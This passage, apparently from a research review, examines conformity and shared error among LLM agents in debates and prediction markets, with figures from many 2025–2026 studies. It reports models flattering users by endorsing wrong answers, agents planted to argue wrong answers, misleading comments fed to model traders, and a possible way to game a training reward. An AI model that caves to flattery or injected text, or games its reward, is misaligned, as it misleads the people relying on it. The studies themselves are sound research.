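Of the 960 changes, 349 were useful, 295 were harmful and 316 went from one wrong answer to another. The useful and harmful counts were close partly because many agents had no peer with the right answer. This was true of 891 of the 1,811 pairs where the agent started wrong and stayed wrong when alone. The table leaves out those 891 pairs and shows how often agents switched after seeing only their peers' answers.

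| Peers (of four) who shared the agent's first answer | Right answers given up for a peer's wrong one | Wrong answers given up for a peer's right one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 60.1% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 34.0% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 18.9% |

When a single peer disagreed with everyone else, agents followed it three times as often when it was right as when it was wrong. They saw no arguments, so they probably recognised the right answer while working through the question again. After adjustment for differences in peer support, agents made useful changes in 33.1% of cases and harmful ones in 24.4%.

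The group's decisions improved less than individual answers. A plain vote on the first answers was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions, and this rose to 77.35% after either solo revision or full debate. Compared with solo revision, debate corrected 107 group answers but made 107 others wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found a similar result with ten copies of a small model (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral-3-8B) on hard mathematics and science questions. The agents had no assigned roles and debated for three rounds. Debate was no more accurate than having agents revise their answers alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In another control, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, which helps separate the effect of relevant arguments from the effect of a longer prompt.

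In the most extreme setting, agents adopted the most common peer answer 85.5% of the time. That figure measures conformity rather than damage, because it includes cases where the most common answer was right. A more direct measure of damage is the gap between the share of questions where some agent had the right answer and the share where the vote chose it, which reached 32.3 percentage points. The agents may have had less of their peers' reasoning to consider than the word "debate" suggests, because the software cut each peer's reasoning to about 140 tokens.

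### Predicting which agents will give in

Software that could predict harmful changes could limit its protection to the agents at risk. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on information from the first round. The paper tested it on 1,466 pairs where the agent started right and kept its answer when alone, 295 of which ended in a harmful change. The classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

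Four features describing how the peers' answers were divided gave an AUC of 0.79. The most informative were the size of the largest group that gave the same wrong answer and the number of peers who shared the agent's answer. Four other features, including confidence, gave 0.48, no better than guessing. GPT-4o's stated confidence barely differed between right answers, where it averaged 99.5 out of 100, and wrong ones, where it averaged 97.2.

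The researchers then changed the prompt for the 20% of pairs with the highest predicted risk. They told agents to re-evaluate the question independently, and to switch only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong and the alternative was better. Harmful changes fell from 155 to 115 of 294, or by 13.6 percentage points, and accuracy rose by 14.6 points. The same prompt had no significant effect on a random 20% of pairs or on the 20% with the lowest predicted risk.

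But every agent in this experiment had started with the right answer, so there were no useful corrections to lose. Choosing those agents required the answer key, as did computing one of the most informative features, the size of the largest group supporting a wrong answer.

For a more realistic test, the researchers used nine features that need no answer key. These predicted whether an agent would adopt any peer's answer with an AUC of 0.80, but whether it would make a harmful change with an AUC of only 0.66. The researchers ranked all 5,200 pairs by the chance of adopting any peer's answer and gave the new prompt to the top fifth, or 1,040 pairs. Converting their percentages into counts gives:

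| Effect of the prompt on 1,040 pairs | Highest-risk fifth | Random fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes avoided | 15 | 7 |
| Useful changes lost | 22 | 16 |
| Switches between wrong answers avoided | 57 | 15 |
| Net change in right answers | −8 | −11 |

In the highest-risk fifth, the prompt saved 15 right answers and lost 22. Changes to answers that no peer had given account for one more lost, which makes a net loss of eight. The 95% interval for the net effect runs from 36 fewer right answers to 21 more, so the prompt may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped. One reason is that only 37% of the first answers on these disputed questions were right, so most of the agents it made more stubborn were keeping wrong answers.

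Software could instead let agents revise their answers freely and then filter out the bad revisions. *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues that no such filter separates harmful revisions from useful ones, because that requires knowing whether the agent's own answer was right. A filter would need evidence from outside the answer, such as a calculator's result on an arithmetic problem.

### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

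In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested four small open models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, then read one-line answers from six scripted peers and answered again. In one condition, all six peers gave the right answer, and in another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The table shows how often models made each kind of change.

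| Model | Harmful changes, mixed → all wrong | Useful changes, mixed → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Harmful changes rose by 47.3 points and useful ones by 18.8, but the votes also shift more when all the peers are wrong than when they are all right. The right answer already leads by three votes to one in the mixed condition, so making all the peers right adds only three votes. Making them all wrong removes three right votes and puts six behind a single wrong answer. A model equally open to right and wrong peers would still show a larger rise in harmful changes.

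Comparing only the unanimous groups reduces the gap to 11.4 points, and question difficulty could explain part of that. Qu and colleagues point out that questions a model first got wrong are probably harder for it, and that an answer without an explanation gives it little help. Qwen switched to its peers' answer almost every time, whether that answer was right or wrong. The results don't contradict the finding that GPT-4o made useful changes more often than harmful ones, because that comparison adjusted for the number of peers on each side.

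An answer may sway models even when it isn't attributed to a peer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), repeating "The answer is X" without naming a source produced harmful changes in 66.5% of cases when X was wrong, compared with 10.3% when the researchers only asked again. When X was right, the same statement produced useful changes in 63.1% of cases. Removing names and titles from messages would therefore leave much of the harmful influence in place.

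Qu and colleagues also tried two common prompting methods. One of them, asking for step-by-step reasoning, reduced harmful changes from 63.9% to 36.5% when all peers agreed on a wrong answer, but it also made useful changes less common. The model's earlier reasoning stayed in the conversation, which may have made the model more likely to keep its first answer, whether or not it was right.

The other method asked the model to reflect on the conversation after its second answer and revise again if necessary. Harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, and useful changes fell from 52.7% to 33.4% when peers were unanimously right. Reflection removed 36% of harmful changes and 37% of useful ones, so it made the models less likely to change their answers but no more selective. In many cases the model went back to its first answer.

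### Credibility scores

A developer can tell an agent which peers to trust instead of making it suspicious of all of them. Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues tested this in *Too Polite to Disagree* (2026), using six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. A user stated a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and the agents said whether the user was right. Over four more rounds, they read each other's one-word verdicts and could change their own.

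Before the debates, the researchers measured how readily each model gave in to a user. They asked it other questions neutrally, then asked again with a user's wrong answer attached. One of their scores is

sycophancy = (times the model endorsed the user's answer) / (questions on which its own answer had been different)

They turned the scores into four levels, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", and showed each agent its peers' levels. These labels raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 points and that of Llama 3B, the weakest model, by 22 points. The small Llama models also had less influence. For example, Llama 8B's share of the peer influence on Llama 3B fell from 21% to 10%. The scores worked better than random labels, so a general warning about sycophancy cannot explain the whole gain. Kasprova and colleagues report a 14% gain with the same scores on 15 further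 subjects.

The remedy needs only one round of scoring and a few extra lines in the prompt. It relies on a peer's record of giving in to users and doesn't examine arguments, which this experiment didn't include. Batra and colleagues had already found that a peer's stated track record affects how much agents heed that peer, and here the record came from a measurement.

The experiment's main weakness is that the user was wrong in every test. An agent that always replied "incorrect" would have scored 100%, so the experiment measures how well agents resist wrong claims but not whether they accept correct ones. If users are often right, labels that make agents distrust agreement with the user could lower accuracy. Kasprova and colleagues say that their scores need no answer key, but they calculated the scores from user claims they had deliberately made wrong. If they hadn't known whether the claims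 were wrong, the scores would also have penalised a model that rightly accepted a correction from the user.

### Mixing models to soften a tipping point

In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Maya Okawa derives the tipping point into collective bias from an equation that physicists use for magnets. Each agent chooses between two options, coded +1 and −1, and m(t) is the average choice in round t. In a large group of identical agents,

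m(t + 1) = tanh[(λ z m(t) + h) / T]

where λ is the strength of conformity, z the number of peers each agent reads, h the agents' own preference and T the sampling temperature. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and +1. The tipping point is at λz/T = 1. Above it, the group amplifies even a weak preference into near agreement.

Suppose h/T is 0.05, so that an agent on its own chooses the favoured option 52.5% of the time. If λz/T is 0.5, the share of agents choosing it settles at 55%. If λz/T is 2, the share reaches 81% after three rounds of reading and settles at 98%. In groups of three to ten agents, chance variation turns the sharp threshold into a gradual rise.

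According to the equation, a developer can weaken collective bias by raising the temperature, having agents read fewer peers or making them less conformist. Mixing models also helps, because each model has its own curve and averaging different curves gives a flatter one. Opposite biases also partly cancel.

Okawa tested this with groups of three agents, adding an adjustable bias towards one option. Groups of identical models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek V3) ended with average choices between −0.7 and 0.5, while groups containing one of each ended between −0.5 and 0.2. The largest share for one option therefore fell from 85% to 75%. Mixing temperatures within a group reduced bias and improved performance on two more realistic tasks, choosing investments and judging pairs of chatbot replies.

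Mixing models weakens all agreement because it has no signal to separate good arguments from bad ones. That makes sense in Okawa's controlled tests, which had no right answers, so any consensus was a bias. On a factual question, h could represent a slight preference for the truth, and the same conformity would then raise the share of right answers from 52.5% to 98%. Mixing models would weaken that effect too. The improvement on the judging task, which Okawa checked against human ratings, shows that mixing models can still help when the shared bias is harmful.

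The evidence for temperature as a safeguard is weaker. A low temperature makes an agent repeat its own preference more consistently, so identical agents will agree more even if they ignore each other. Some of the biased consensus at low temperatures is therefore shared error, although bias also grew from round to round, which suggests that the agents influenced each other too. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* found that raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 lowered conformity only from 29% to 27% on science questions and raised solo changes from 39% to 47%. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that conformity increased when the first answers were more diverse, and that it was already high when each agent read only two peers.

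A mixed group can also help if it keeps peers from agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer. *One Axis, No Brake* reports that a unanimous wrong panel causes about 2.2 times as many harmful revisions as a mixed one. Mixing doesn't prevent this unanimity when the models share an error.

### Training agents to tell good advice from bad

Other methods train the models themselves rather than changing the prompts or the design of the group. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward, to teach a model to recognise reliable peers and extract useful information from what they write. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) describes a related method that trains a model to debate a question from several perspectives within its own reasoning. The reward in this method combines factual accuracy, the required format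 and an "inner voice" score for considering different viewpoints.

A reward for accuracy scores the model's answers against an answer key during training. Suppose that training includes 60 cases where the model starts right and its peers are wrong, and 40 where it starts wrong and they are right. A model that always keeps its answer earns 60 rewards, one that always adopts its peers' answer earns 40, and one that can tell the cases apart earns up to 100. The reward therefore gives the model an incentive to check what its peers say, unlike a prompt that only discourages it from changing its answer.

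This training requires a supply of questions with known answers and access to the model's weights, which users of most commercial models don't have. Once in use, the model has no answer key and has to rely on whatever clues it learned to associate with right answers. If it cannot check a claim, its best policy in the example is to resist every time, which fails when its peers are usually right. A model could also earn the inner-voice part of the reward by writing out several viewpoints without letting any of them affect its answer, since Batra and colleagues found that agents' written reasoning often elaborates on a decision already made.

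## A prediction market of ten copies of one model

A trader who sees only a price can't fall for another agent's bad argument, but this helps little if all the traders hold the same wrong belief before trading starts. Begin and colleagues studied this problem with markets of ten traders, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 0.7. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and each offered the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer.

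An LMSR market maker with b = 100 set the prices. In each of three rounds, the traders took turns in random order. A trader saw the question and the current prices, then stated which answer it believed and its confidence c. If c was above that answer's price p, the software bought shares in the answer for

min(c − p, 0.95) × wealth

Each trader started with $100 and carried its wealth through the 50 questions of a trial, so accurate traders could build up larger budgets.

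Begin and colleagues call this betting rule a heuristic, not the best strategy under the LMSR. As a result, the price can depend heavily on the order of trading. Suppose four traders each have $100 and a confidence of 0.95, with three favouring answer A and one favouring B. If the three trade first, they raise the price of A from 0.50 to 0.80. Because B then costs only 0.20, the fourth trader spends $75 on it, which lowers the price of A to 0.38. If the fourth trader goes first instead, the price of A ends at 0.79. Two more rounds in a new order may reduce this effect, but some of the market's errors could still come from the betting rule rather than the traders' beliefs.

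### More traders, no more accuracy

The table shows how the market performed as Begin and colleagues added traders, with 95% margins of error for accuracy.

| Traders | Accuracy | Error correlation (ρ) | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no market) | 70.2 ± 1.7% | – | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6 ± 4.0% | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0 ± 2.8% | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0 ± 5.8% | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6 ± 1.5% | 0.67 | 1.48 |

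Forty traders did about as well as five, and no market did better than one agent answering alone. Begin and colleagues go further and claim that a ten-agent market, with 67.6% accuracy, fails to match the single agent's 70.2%. But the margin of error on the 67.6% is 5.2 points, so the two figures don't clearly differ. It is also unclear which market the 67.6% describes, because the paper's text calls it all-honest while one of its tables lists nine honest traders and one deliberately wrong one. Two other sets of all-honest markets with ten traders scored 68.0% and 70.4%. The results therefore don't show that the market did worse than one agent.

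Shared error alone can produce a correlation this high. If e is the model's chance of error on a question and ē is the average of e over all questions, copies that answer separately have an error correlation of

ρ = Var(e) / (ē(1 − ē))

Suppose the model has a 90% chance of error on 30% of the questions and a 5% chance on the rest. The copies' errors then have a correlation of 0.72, because the copies mostly fail on the same questions. One copy is right 69.5% of the time, and a vote among many copies is right 70% of the time. Extra copies correct only the model's occasional errors on the easier questions, and they make the wrong answer more likely to win on the hard ones.

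Begin and colleagues' main estimate of the error correlation, 0.70, comes from pairs of honest traders in markets that also contained deliberately wrong ones. The correlation was 0.59 when Llama agents answered in separate runs without a market. In markets of ten honest traders, it was 0.60 in one set of trials and 0.66 in another. Most of the correlation is therefore shared error. Traders may also pass some error on, since each reads the price before answering, but the differences between these figures are too small and the set-ups too varied to measure how much.

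Trading may also have made individual answers worse. The researchers assumed that each trader is wrong 44% of the time to show how rarely independent traders would all be right or all be wrong together. If 44% was the measured average, the traders were right on 56% of questions, compared with 70.2% for the single agent. The market would then have been more accurate than its traders, but the prices or the trading instructions would have lowered the traders' accuracy.

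### Does preference training make the copies agree?

Developers usually pre-train a chatbot on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to train it to imitate example answers. Next, they use preference training, which relies on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one as better. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

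*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) explains why this can narrow a model's answers. For two answers A and B, the ideal result of the training is

odds of A after training = odds before × (odds that people prefer A)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a model gives A and B equal probability and that people prefer A 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5. With β = 0.1, the odds of A rise to 1.5^10, or about 58, and the model then gives A 98% of the time. Before training, ten copies would have split between A and B. Afterwards, nearly all of them choose A, even if A is wrong.

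This kind of training may also explain why the traders state such high confidence. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning gave the small model Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made its calibration worse.

To test whether preference training causes the correlation, Begin and colleagues compared three public models before and after DPO. Two are from Tulu 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and one is from a Princeton research group.

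| Model | ρ before → after DPO | Accuracy before → after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 → 0.80 | 64.4% → 66.7% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 → 0.75 | 67.9% → 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B | 0.18 → 0.64 | 54.3% → 58.8% |

In all three pairs, the error correlation rose by far more than the margin of error. The Princeton pair had the largest rise but is the weakest evidence, because its starting model was close to guessing and random guesses have uncorrelated errors. The Tulu pairs don't have this problem. Some of the shared error comes from pre-training, after which Llama 3.1 8B already had a correlation of 0.36.

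A higher correlation doesn't necessarily make a group less accurate. DPO raised Tulu 3 70B's accuracy by ten points while making its copies more alike. If training lowers a model's chance of error on some question from 40% to 5%, its copies agree more often because they are right more often. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation and accuracy of each version and showed that DPO makes copies fail together more consistently. They did not show that it makes markets worse, because they did not compare the accuracy of markets built from each version.

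They also test low sampling temperature as a rival explanation and find that it contributes less. But lower temperature and DPO can have the same effect, which is to make a model give its most likely answer more consistently. Lowering Llama's temperature from 0.7 to 0.3 raised its correlation from 0.65 to 0.85, almost as large a change as DPO produced in Tulu 3 8B.

A model's answers can become alike before DPO. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed two versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B through the same three stages of training with different data. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, as a share of the variety in the pre-trained model's answers. The "Think" version, which had learned from the worked reasoning of two other models, lost 62% of that variety in supervised fine-tuning and only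 4% in DPO. The "Instruct" version, trained on a broader mix, lost 38% in supervised fine-tuning and 23% in DPO. The result suggests that the training data matters as well as the method, though variety in meaning is not the same as error correlation.

Shared errors are probably more common on TruthfulQA than elsewhere, because its questions target popular misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues found that a majority vote over 16 answers was less accurate on this test than a single answer for every model they tried. On the word problems of GSM8K, the same kind of vote raised the pre-trained model's accuracy by 24 points.

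### Deliberately wrong agents in a market and in a debate

Begin and colleagues also ran the market and a two-round debate, each with ten Llama agents, some of which were instructed to support the wrong answer.

| Deliberately wrong agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 67.6 ± 5.2% | 74.0 ± 2.3% |
| 5 of 10 | 59.2 ± 6.7% | 67.3 ± 4.7% |
| 8 of 10 | 58.8 ± 2.7% | 50.0 ± 11.3% |
| 9 of 10 | 59.6 ± 5.7% | 44.0 ± 4.5% |

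Debate does better than the market with few deliberately wrong agents and worse with many. The gap is clearest in the last row, at 15.6 points. With eight wrong agents, the debate result is too uncertain to establish a difference. The figure with the conflicting labels is in the first row. If it describes an all-honest market, debate did better there even though it had one wrong agent.

The pattern is consistent with what agents share in each design. In a debate with one wrong agent, each honest agent reads eight other honest responses, any of which may contain a reason that corrects that agent's own mistake. With nine wrong agents, the one honest agent reads only arguments for the wrong answer.

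Traders in the market don't see each other's reasons, whether good or misleading. The honest trader sees only that the right answer has a low price. It may treat that price as evidence against its view, but if it keeps its view, the betting rule makes it spend more than it would at a higher price.

In the market, a trader's past mistakes also reduce its influence on later questions. A trader that loses 45% of its wealth on each of five bets has 5% of its original wealth left for the sixth question, while a debater that was wrong on the same five questions has as much influence on the sixth as before. The experiment can't show how much of the market's advantage comes from hiding arguments and how much from carrying wealth over between questions.

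Begin and colleagues attribute the debate's collapse to misleading arguments that spread faster than agents can correct them. They may be right, but if a majority vote decides the debate, as in Du and colleagues' procedure, nine wrong agents can win without persuading anyone. A vote among the same agents without debate would have shown how much harm the arguments added.

Neither design handles a dishonest majority well. With nine wrong agents, the market scores ten points less than one honest agent working alone, which scores about 70%. Guessing scores 50% on these questions. Debate's 74.0% is not clearly better than a single agent's score either, because in the experiment where one Llama agent revised its own work, its first answers were right 76.4% of the time.

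### Making the traders less alike

Begin and colleagues tried two ways of varying the traders without adding another model, in markets where every trader was honest. They either gave the ten copies different temperatures, from 0.2 to 1.8, or assigned them different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert.

| Traders | Accuracy | ρ | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 70.4 ± 5.9% | 0.60 | 1.57 |
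| Different temperatures | 66.0 ± 3.5% | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| Different roles | 73.2 ± 5.2% | 0.44 | 2.05 |

Both changes lowered the correlation by about the same amount. Varying the temperatures seems to lower accuracy and varying the roles seems to raise it somewhat, but the margins of error are too wide to confirm either effect. Varying the roles requires only a different prompt for each agent, so it is the easier change to try first.

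Random mistakes also lower the correlation, so a lower correlation is not useful in itself. When the researchers raised the temperature of single Llama agents to 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the effective number rose to 3.43, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 61.9%. A developer who tried only to raise the effective number would have preferred this less accurate group.

Using more than one model family reduced the correlation further. Across Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between agents from different families. Begin and colleagues calculate from the 0.40 that ten agents have an effective number of about 2.2. That is too high for a market of two families, because many of its pairs are still copies. With five Llama and five Qwen traders, 20 of the 45 pairs come from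 the same family. If the other 25 have the average correlation of 0.40, the overall average is 0.49 and the effective number is 1.9, slightly less than with roles. The researchers give no accuracy for a mixed market, and adding a weaker model could lower it, as it did in debate.

Larger models from different companies may be more alike in their errors than these small ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. He reports an average error correlation of 0.77 and concludes that the three models act like a single noisy source.

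The 0.77 is much weaker evidence than it appears. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose that two agents ignore the questions and each pick a random number between 0 and 1, and that half of the events happen. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4 and the random forecasts a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between the two agents' errors is

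(1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75

Two agents with nothing in common would therefore score almost as high as the real models. The figure is also not comparable with Begin and colleagues' ρ, which is calculated from lists of right and wrong answers.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, raise a different doubt about mixing providers. They had seven models trade in 64 invented market scenarios and removed the part of each trade that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between capable models than between weak ones, and sharing a provider made no significant difference to the correlation. This is consistent with the lower correlation Begin and colleagues found between model families, because they compared families with exact copies, while Ross and colleagues compared only different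 models.

The finding by Ross and colleagues also needs some caution because their 21 pairs come from only seven models and so aren't independent observations. The part of a trade that remains after this adjustment includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, so it isn't necessarily an error. Capable models might agree more because they use the same information well.

A developer could also keep a varied group and learn how much weight to give each model. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) did this with 15 models and resolved questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction site. He fitted the weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 settled after every model's training data ended. The weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the simple mean. Douven attributes the improvement to the models' different error patterns,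 because the largest weights tended to go to models whose errors were least correlated with the others', rather than to the most accurate ones.

The evidence for that explanation is weak. With only 15 models, a link as strong as the one between weight and independence would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Always answering 0.5 would have scored 0.25, which is better than the simple mean and only slightly worse than the weighted one. Much of the gain could therefore come from weights that pull overconfident forecasts back towards 0.5. A formula using just two models scored 0.243, and it can't produce a forecast below 0.27 or above 0.73.

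### The same documents and remembered outcomes

Different models can still share an error if they read the same material, as the five runs of the merger-forecasting system did. In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Song (2026) varied how much material agents had in common. The agents traded cryptocurrencies on the same past minute-by-minute prices and could not communicate. Each also retrieved documents to inform its decisions.

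As the share of documents the agents had in common rose from none to all, the average correlation between two agents' trades rose from 0.04 to 0.41. Song measured agreement in actions, not errors, so some of the agreement could have been on good trades. But average profits did not rise consistently as agreement increased, which suggests that the extra agreement brought little benefit. Giving agents different documents would reduce this source of correlation, but an agent might then miss an important one.

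Ross and colleagues show how much damage shared material can do when it is wrong. In their simulated market, an asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Each market combined one model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash) with traders that bought and sold at random. When the commentary was neutral, the models kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did alone.

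The researchers then gave every model trader eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When the true value rose to 120, a trader who believed the comments would estimate it at about 92 to 96 and sell at a price of 100 when it should buy. In markets of only model traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times that of random traders alone. Every order moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but when they were misleading, only 68% of orders did so for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the most capable of the three.

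The comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so some of the damage may have occurred because agents followed the instruction without believing the estimate. Ross and colleagues argue that mixing models would not remove an error from a common source. Their formula supports this, but they did not test it, because each simulated market contained only one model.

Training data can have a similar effect. If a question's outcome was public before a model's training data ended, the model may remember the answer instead of forecasting it, which researchers call contamination. The 11 models in Douven's study with enough questions on both sides of that date were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on the older questions. On his original set of 208 questions, which included many older ones, the average forecast of five small open models had a Brier score 35.8% worse than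 that of ten commercial models. On the 94 newer questions, it was 8.9% worse.

Models that remember the same outcome will all be right about it, and they will all lose that advantage when the questions are new. A developer who tests a market on old questions could therefore overestimate both its accuracy and the value of adding more capable traders. Douven did not compare error correlations on old and new questions, so his results show that contamination inflates measured skill, but they don't show how much it adds to shared error.

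TruthfulQA raises the same concern because it has been public since 2021. Begin and colleagues acknowledge that the models' errors may be correlated partly because the models all saw the test during pre-training, and they suggest repeating the experiment on questions the models cannot have seen.

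## How a wrong price is corrected, and how long it can last

In a market of identical traders, the price may be wrong because they all hold the same wrong belief. It can also be wrong because one overconfident or dishonest trader moved it. The usual argument is that an error caused by one trader doesn't last, because other traders can make money by correcting it. For this to work, the wrong price has to offer a worthwhile profit, and some trader has to have better information, have enough money to move the price, and trust its own information over the price.

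In the earlier LMSR example, with b = 100, an agent pushed the price of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.8. Suppose a second trader has good reason to believe the probability is 0.3. It buys "no" shares until the price of "yes" falls to 0.3. This costs 100 × log(0.8/0.3) = 98.1, and the trader expects a net gain of 58.3. All four premises hold here, so a single trade corrects the price.

If the second trader has only 20 to spend, it can lower the price only to 0.8 × exp(−20/100) = 0.655. The third premise fails here, because the trader knows the price is wrong but lacks the money to correct it. Five such traders could together bring the price back to 0.3.

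If the trader has the money but averages its belief with the price, its new belief is 0.55, and it stops trading when the price reaches that level, after spending 37.5. This time the fourth premise fails. Averaging is reasonable because a price often reflects facts that a trader doesn't know. If two more traders with a belief of 0.3 did the same, the price would fall to 0.43 and then 0.36, so averaging delays the correction but doesn't prevent it.

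The second premise fails if every trader believes the probability is 0.8, as copies of one model might. No trader then expects to profit from selling, however much money they have.

The first premise is weakest for small errors. A trader who believes 0.50 and finds a price of 0.55 has to spend 9.5 to correct it and expects to gain only 0.5. The gap is a tenth of the one in the main example, but the expected gain is less than a hundredth of the gain there. A return of about 5% on the money spent is attractive if the market resolves next month, but much less so if the money is tied up for a year. *Beyond Forecasting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading agent that, for this reason, ranks possible bets by their expected return per month.

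### Random shocks to 817 markets

The best evidence on how long a wrong price lasts comes from *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025), an experiment on Manifold, where traders could convert their play money into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 yes-or-no markets to three groups. They made one bet in each market in the first two groups, raising the price by 5 percentage points in the first group and lowering it by 5 in the second. They made no bets in the third.

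Immediately after the bets, the average prices of the two shocked groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. If other traders had fully corrected the shocks, this gap would have closed.

| Time after the bet | Remaining gap | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

The 60-day figure includes 46 markets that had already resolved. In the other 771, the gap was still 5.9 points. The standard error of the 60-day gap is 1.4 points for the full sample, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. These results conflict with an earlier view among economists that manipulation affects prices only briefly. Rasooly and Rozzi contrast the results with a 1998 experiment by Colin Camerer, in which random bets on racehorses had no visible effect after about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled his bets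 after about 12 minutes, so other bettors had less to correct.

Recovery was faster in busier markets and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, where traders could find an independent forecast.

| Type of market | Recovery after one week | Other markets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.04 |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.10 |
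| More traders than the median | 33% | 17% | 0.06 |
| More comments than the median | 31% | 16% | 0.07 |
| Higher total volume than the median | 31% | 19% | 0.19 |

All five differences are in the expected direction, but only the first is statistically significant at the 5% level. They also overlap, since a market with many traders tends to have more trades and comments. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, only 37% of the shock had disappeared after a week.

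### Why the shocks lasted

The reward for correcting these prices was tiny. Rasooly and Rozzi left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, or $2. In a market that started at 0.5, a trader who reversed the shock could expect to gain about 5% of the money spent, or at most about 10 cents. Many markets also had few visitors, and the average volume in the day before the bet was worth about 25 cents.

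Larger rewards might therefore have sped up correction. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time with shocks of 4 points. The gap fell from 8 points to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six, a recovery of 42%. That is faster than in the first experiment, but these markets were also busier on average. Among markets with some trading in the day before the bet, recovery was 43% with the cash currency and 51% with the play currency. The follow-up shows no clear benefit from cash, though it is too small to rule one out.

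The researchers also simulated a market to see which conditions slow the correction. In the basic version, 11 traders have 100 units of money each and beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 1. An outsider pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.55, and then one randomly chosen trader at a time adjusts its holdings. The traders avoid large risks, so they don't bet everything they have. In some versions, they also move their beliefs towards the price:

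new belief = λ × price + (1 − λ) × own belief

In the worked example above, the trader who stopped at 0.55 used λ = 0.5. The table shows how much of the shock had disappeared once the price settled.

| Simulated market | Final recovery |
|---|---|
| Basic version (11 traders, λ = 0) | 40% |
| λ = 0.4 | 33% |
| λ = 0.8 | 16% |
| λ = 1 | 0% |
| 61 traders | 82% |
| 11 traders who all believe 0.5 | 52% |

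Even traders who ignore the price when forming their beliefs leave most of the shock in place, because they have too little money to correct it at the level of risk they are willing to take. Adding traders helps because each brings another 100 units. At λ = 1, the traders believe whatever price they see, so the error is permanent.

The last row of the table matters for markets of copies because traders who agree with each other undo a random shock more completely, but they return the price to whatever they all believe. If they all believed 0.5 when 0.55 was right, and a shock moved the price to 0.55, they would push it back to 0.5. Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment also measures whether a price returns to its earlier level, which is not always the right one.

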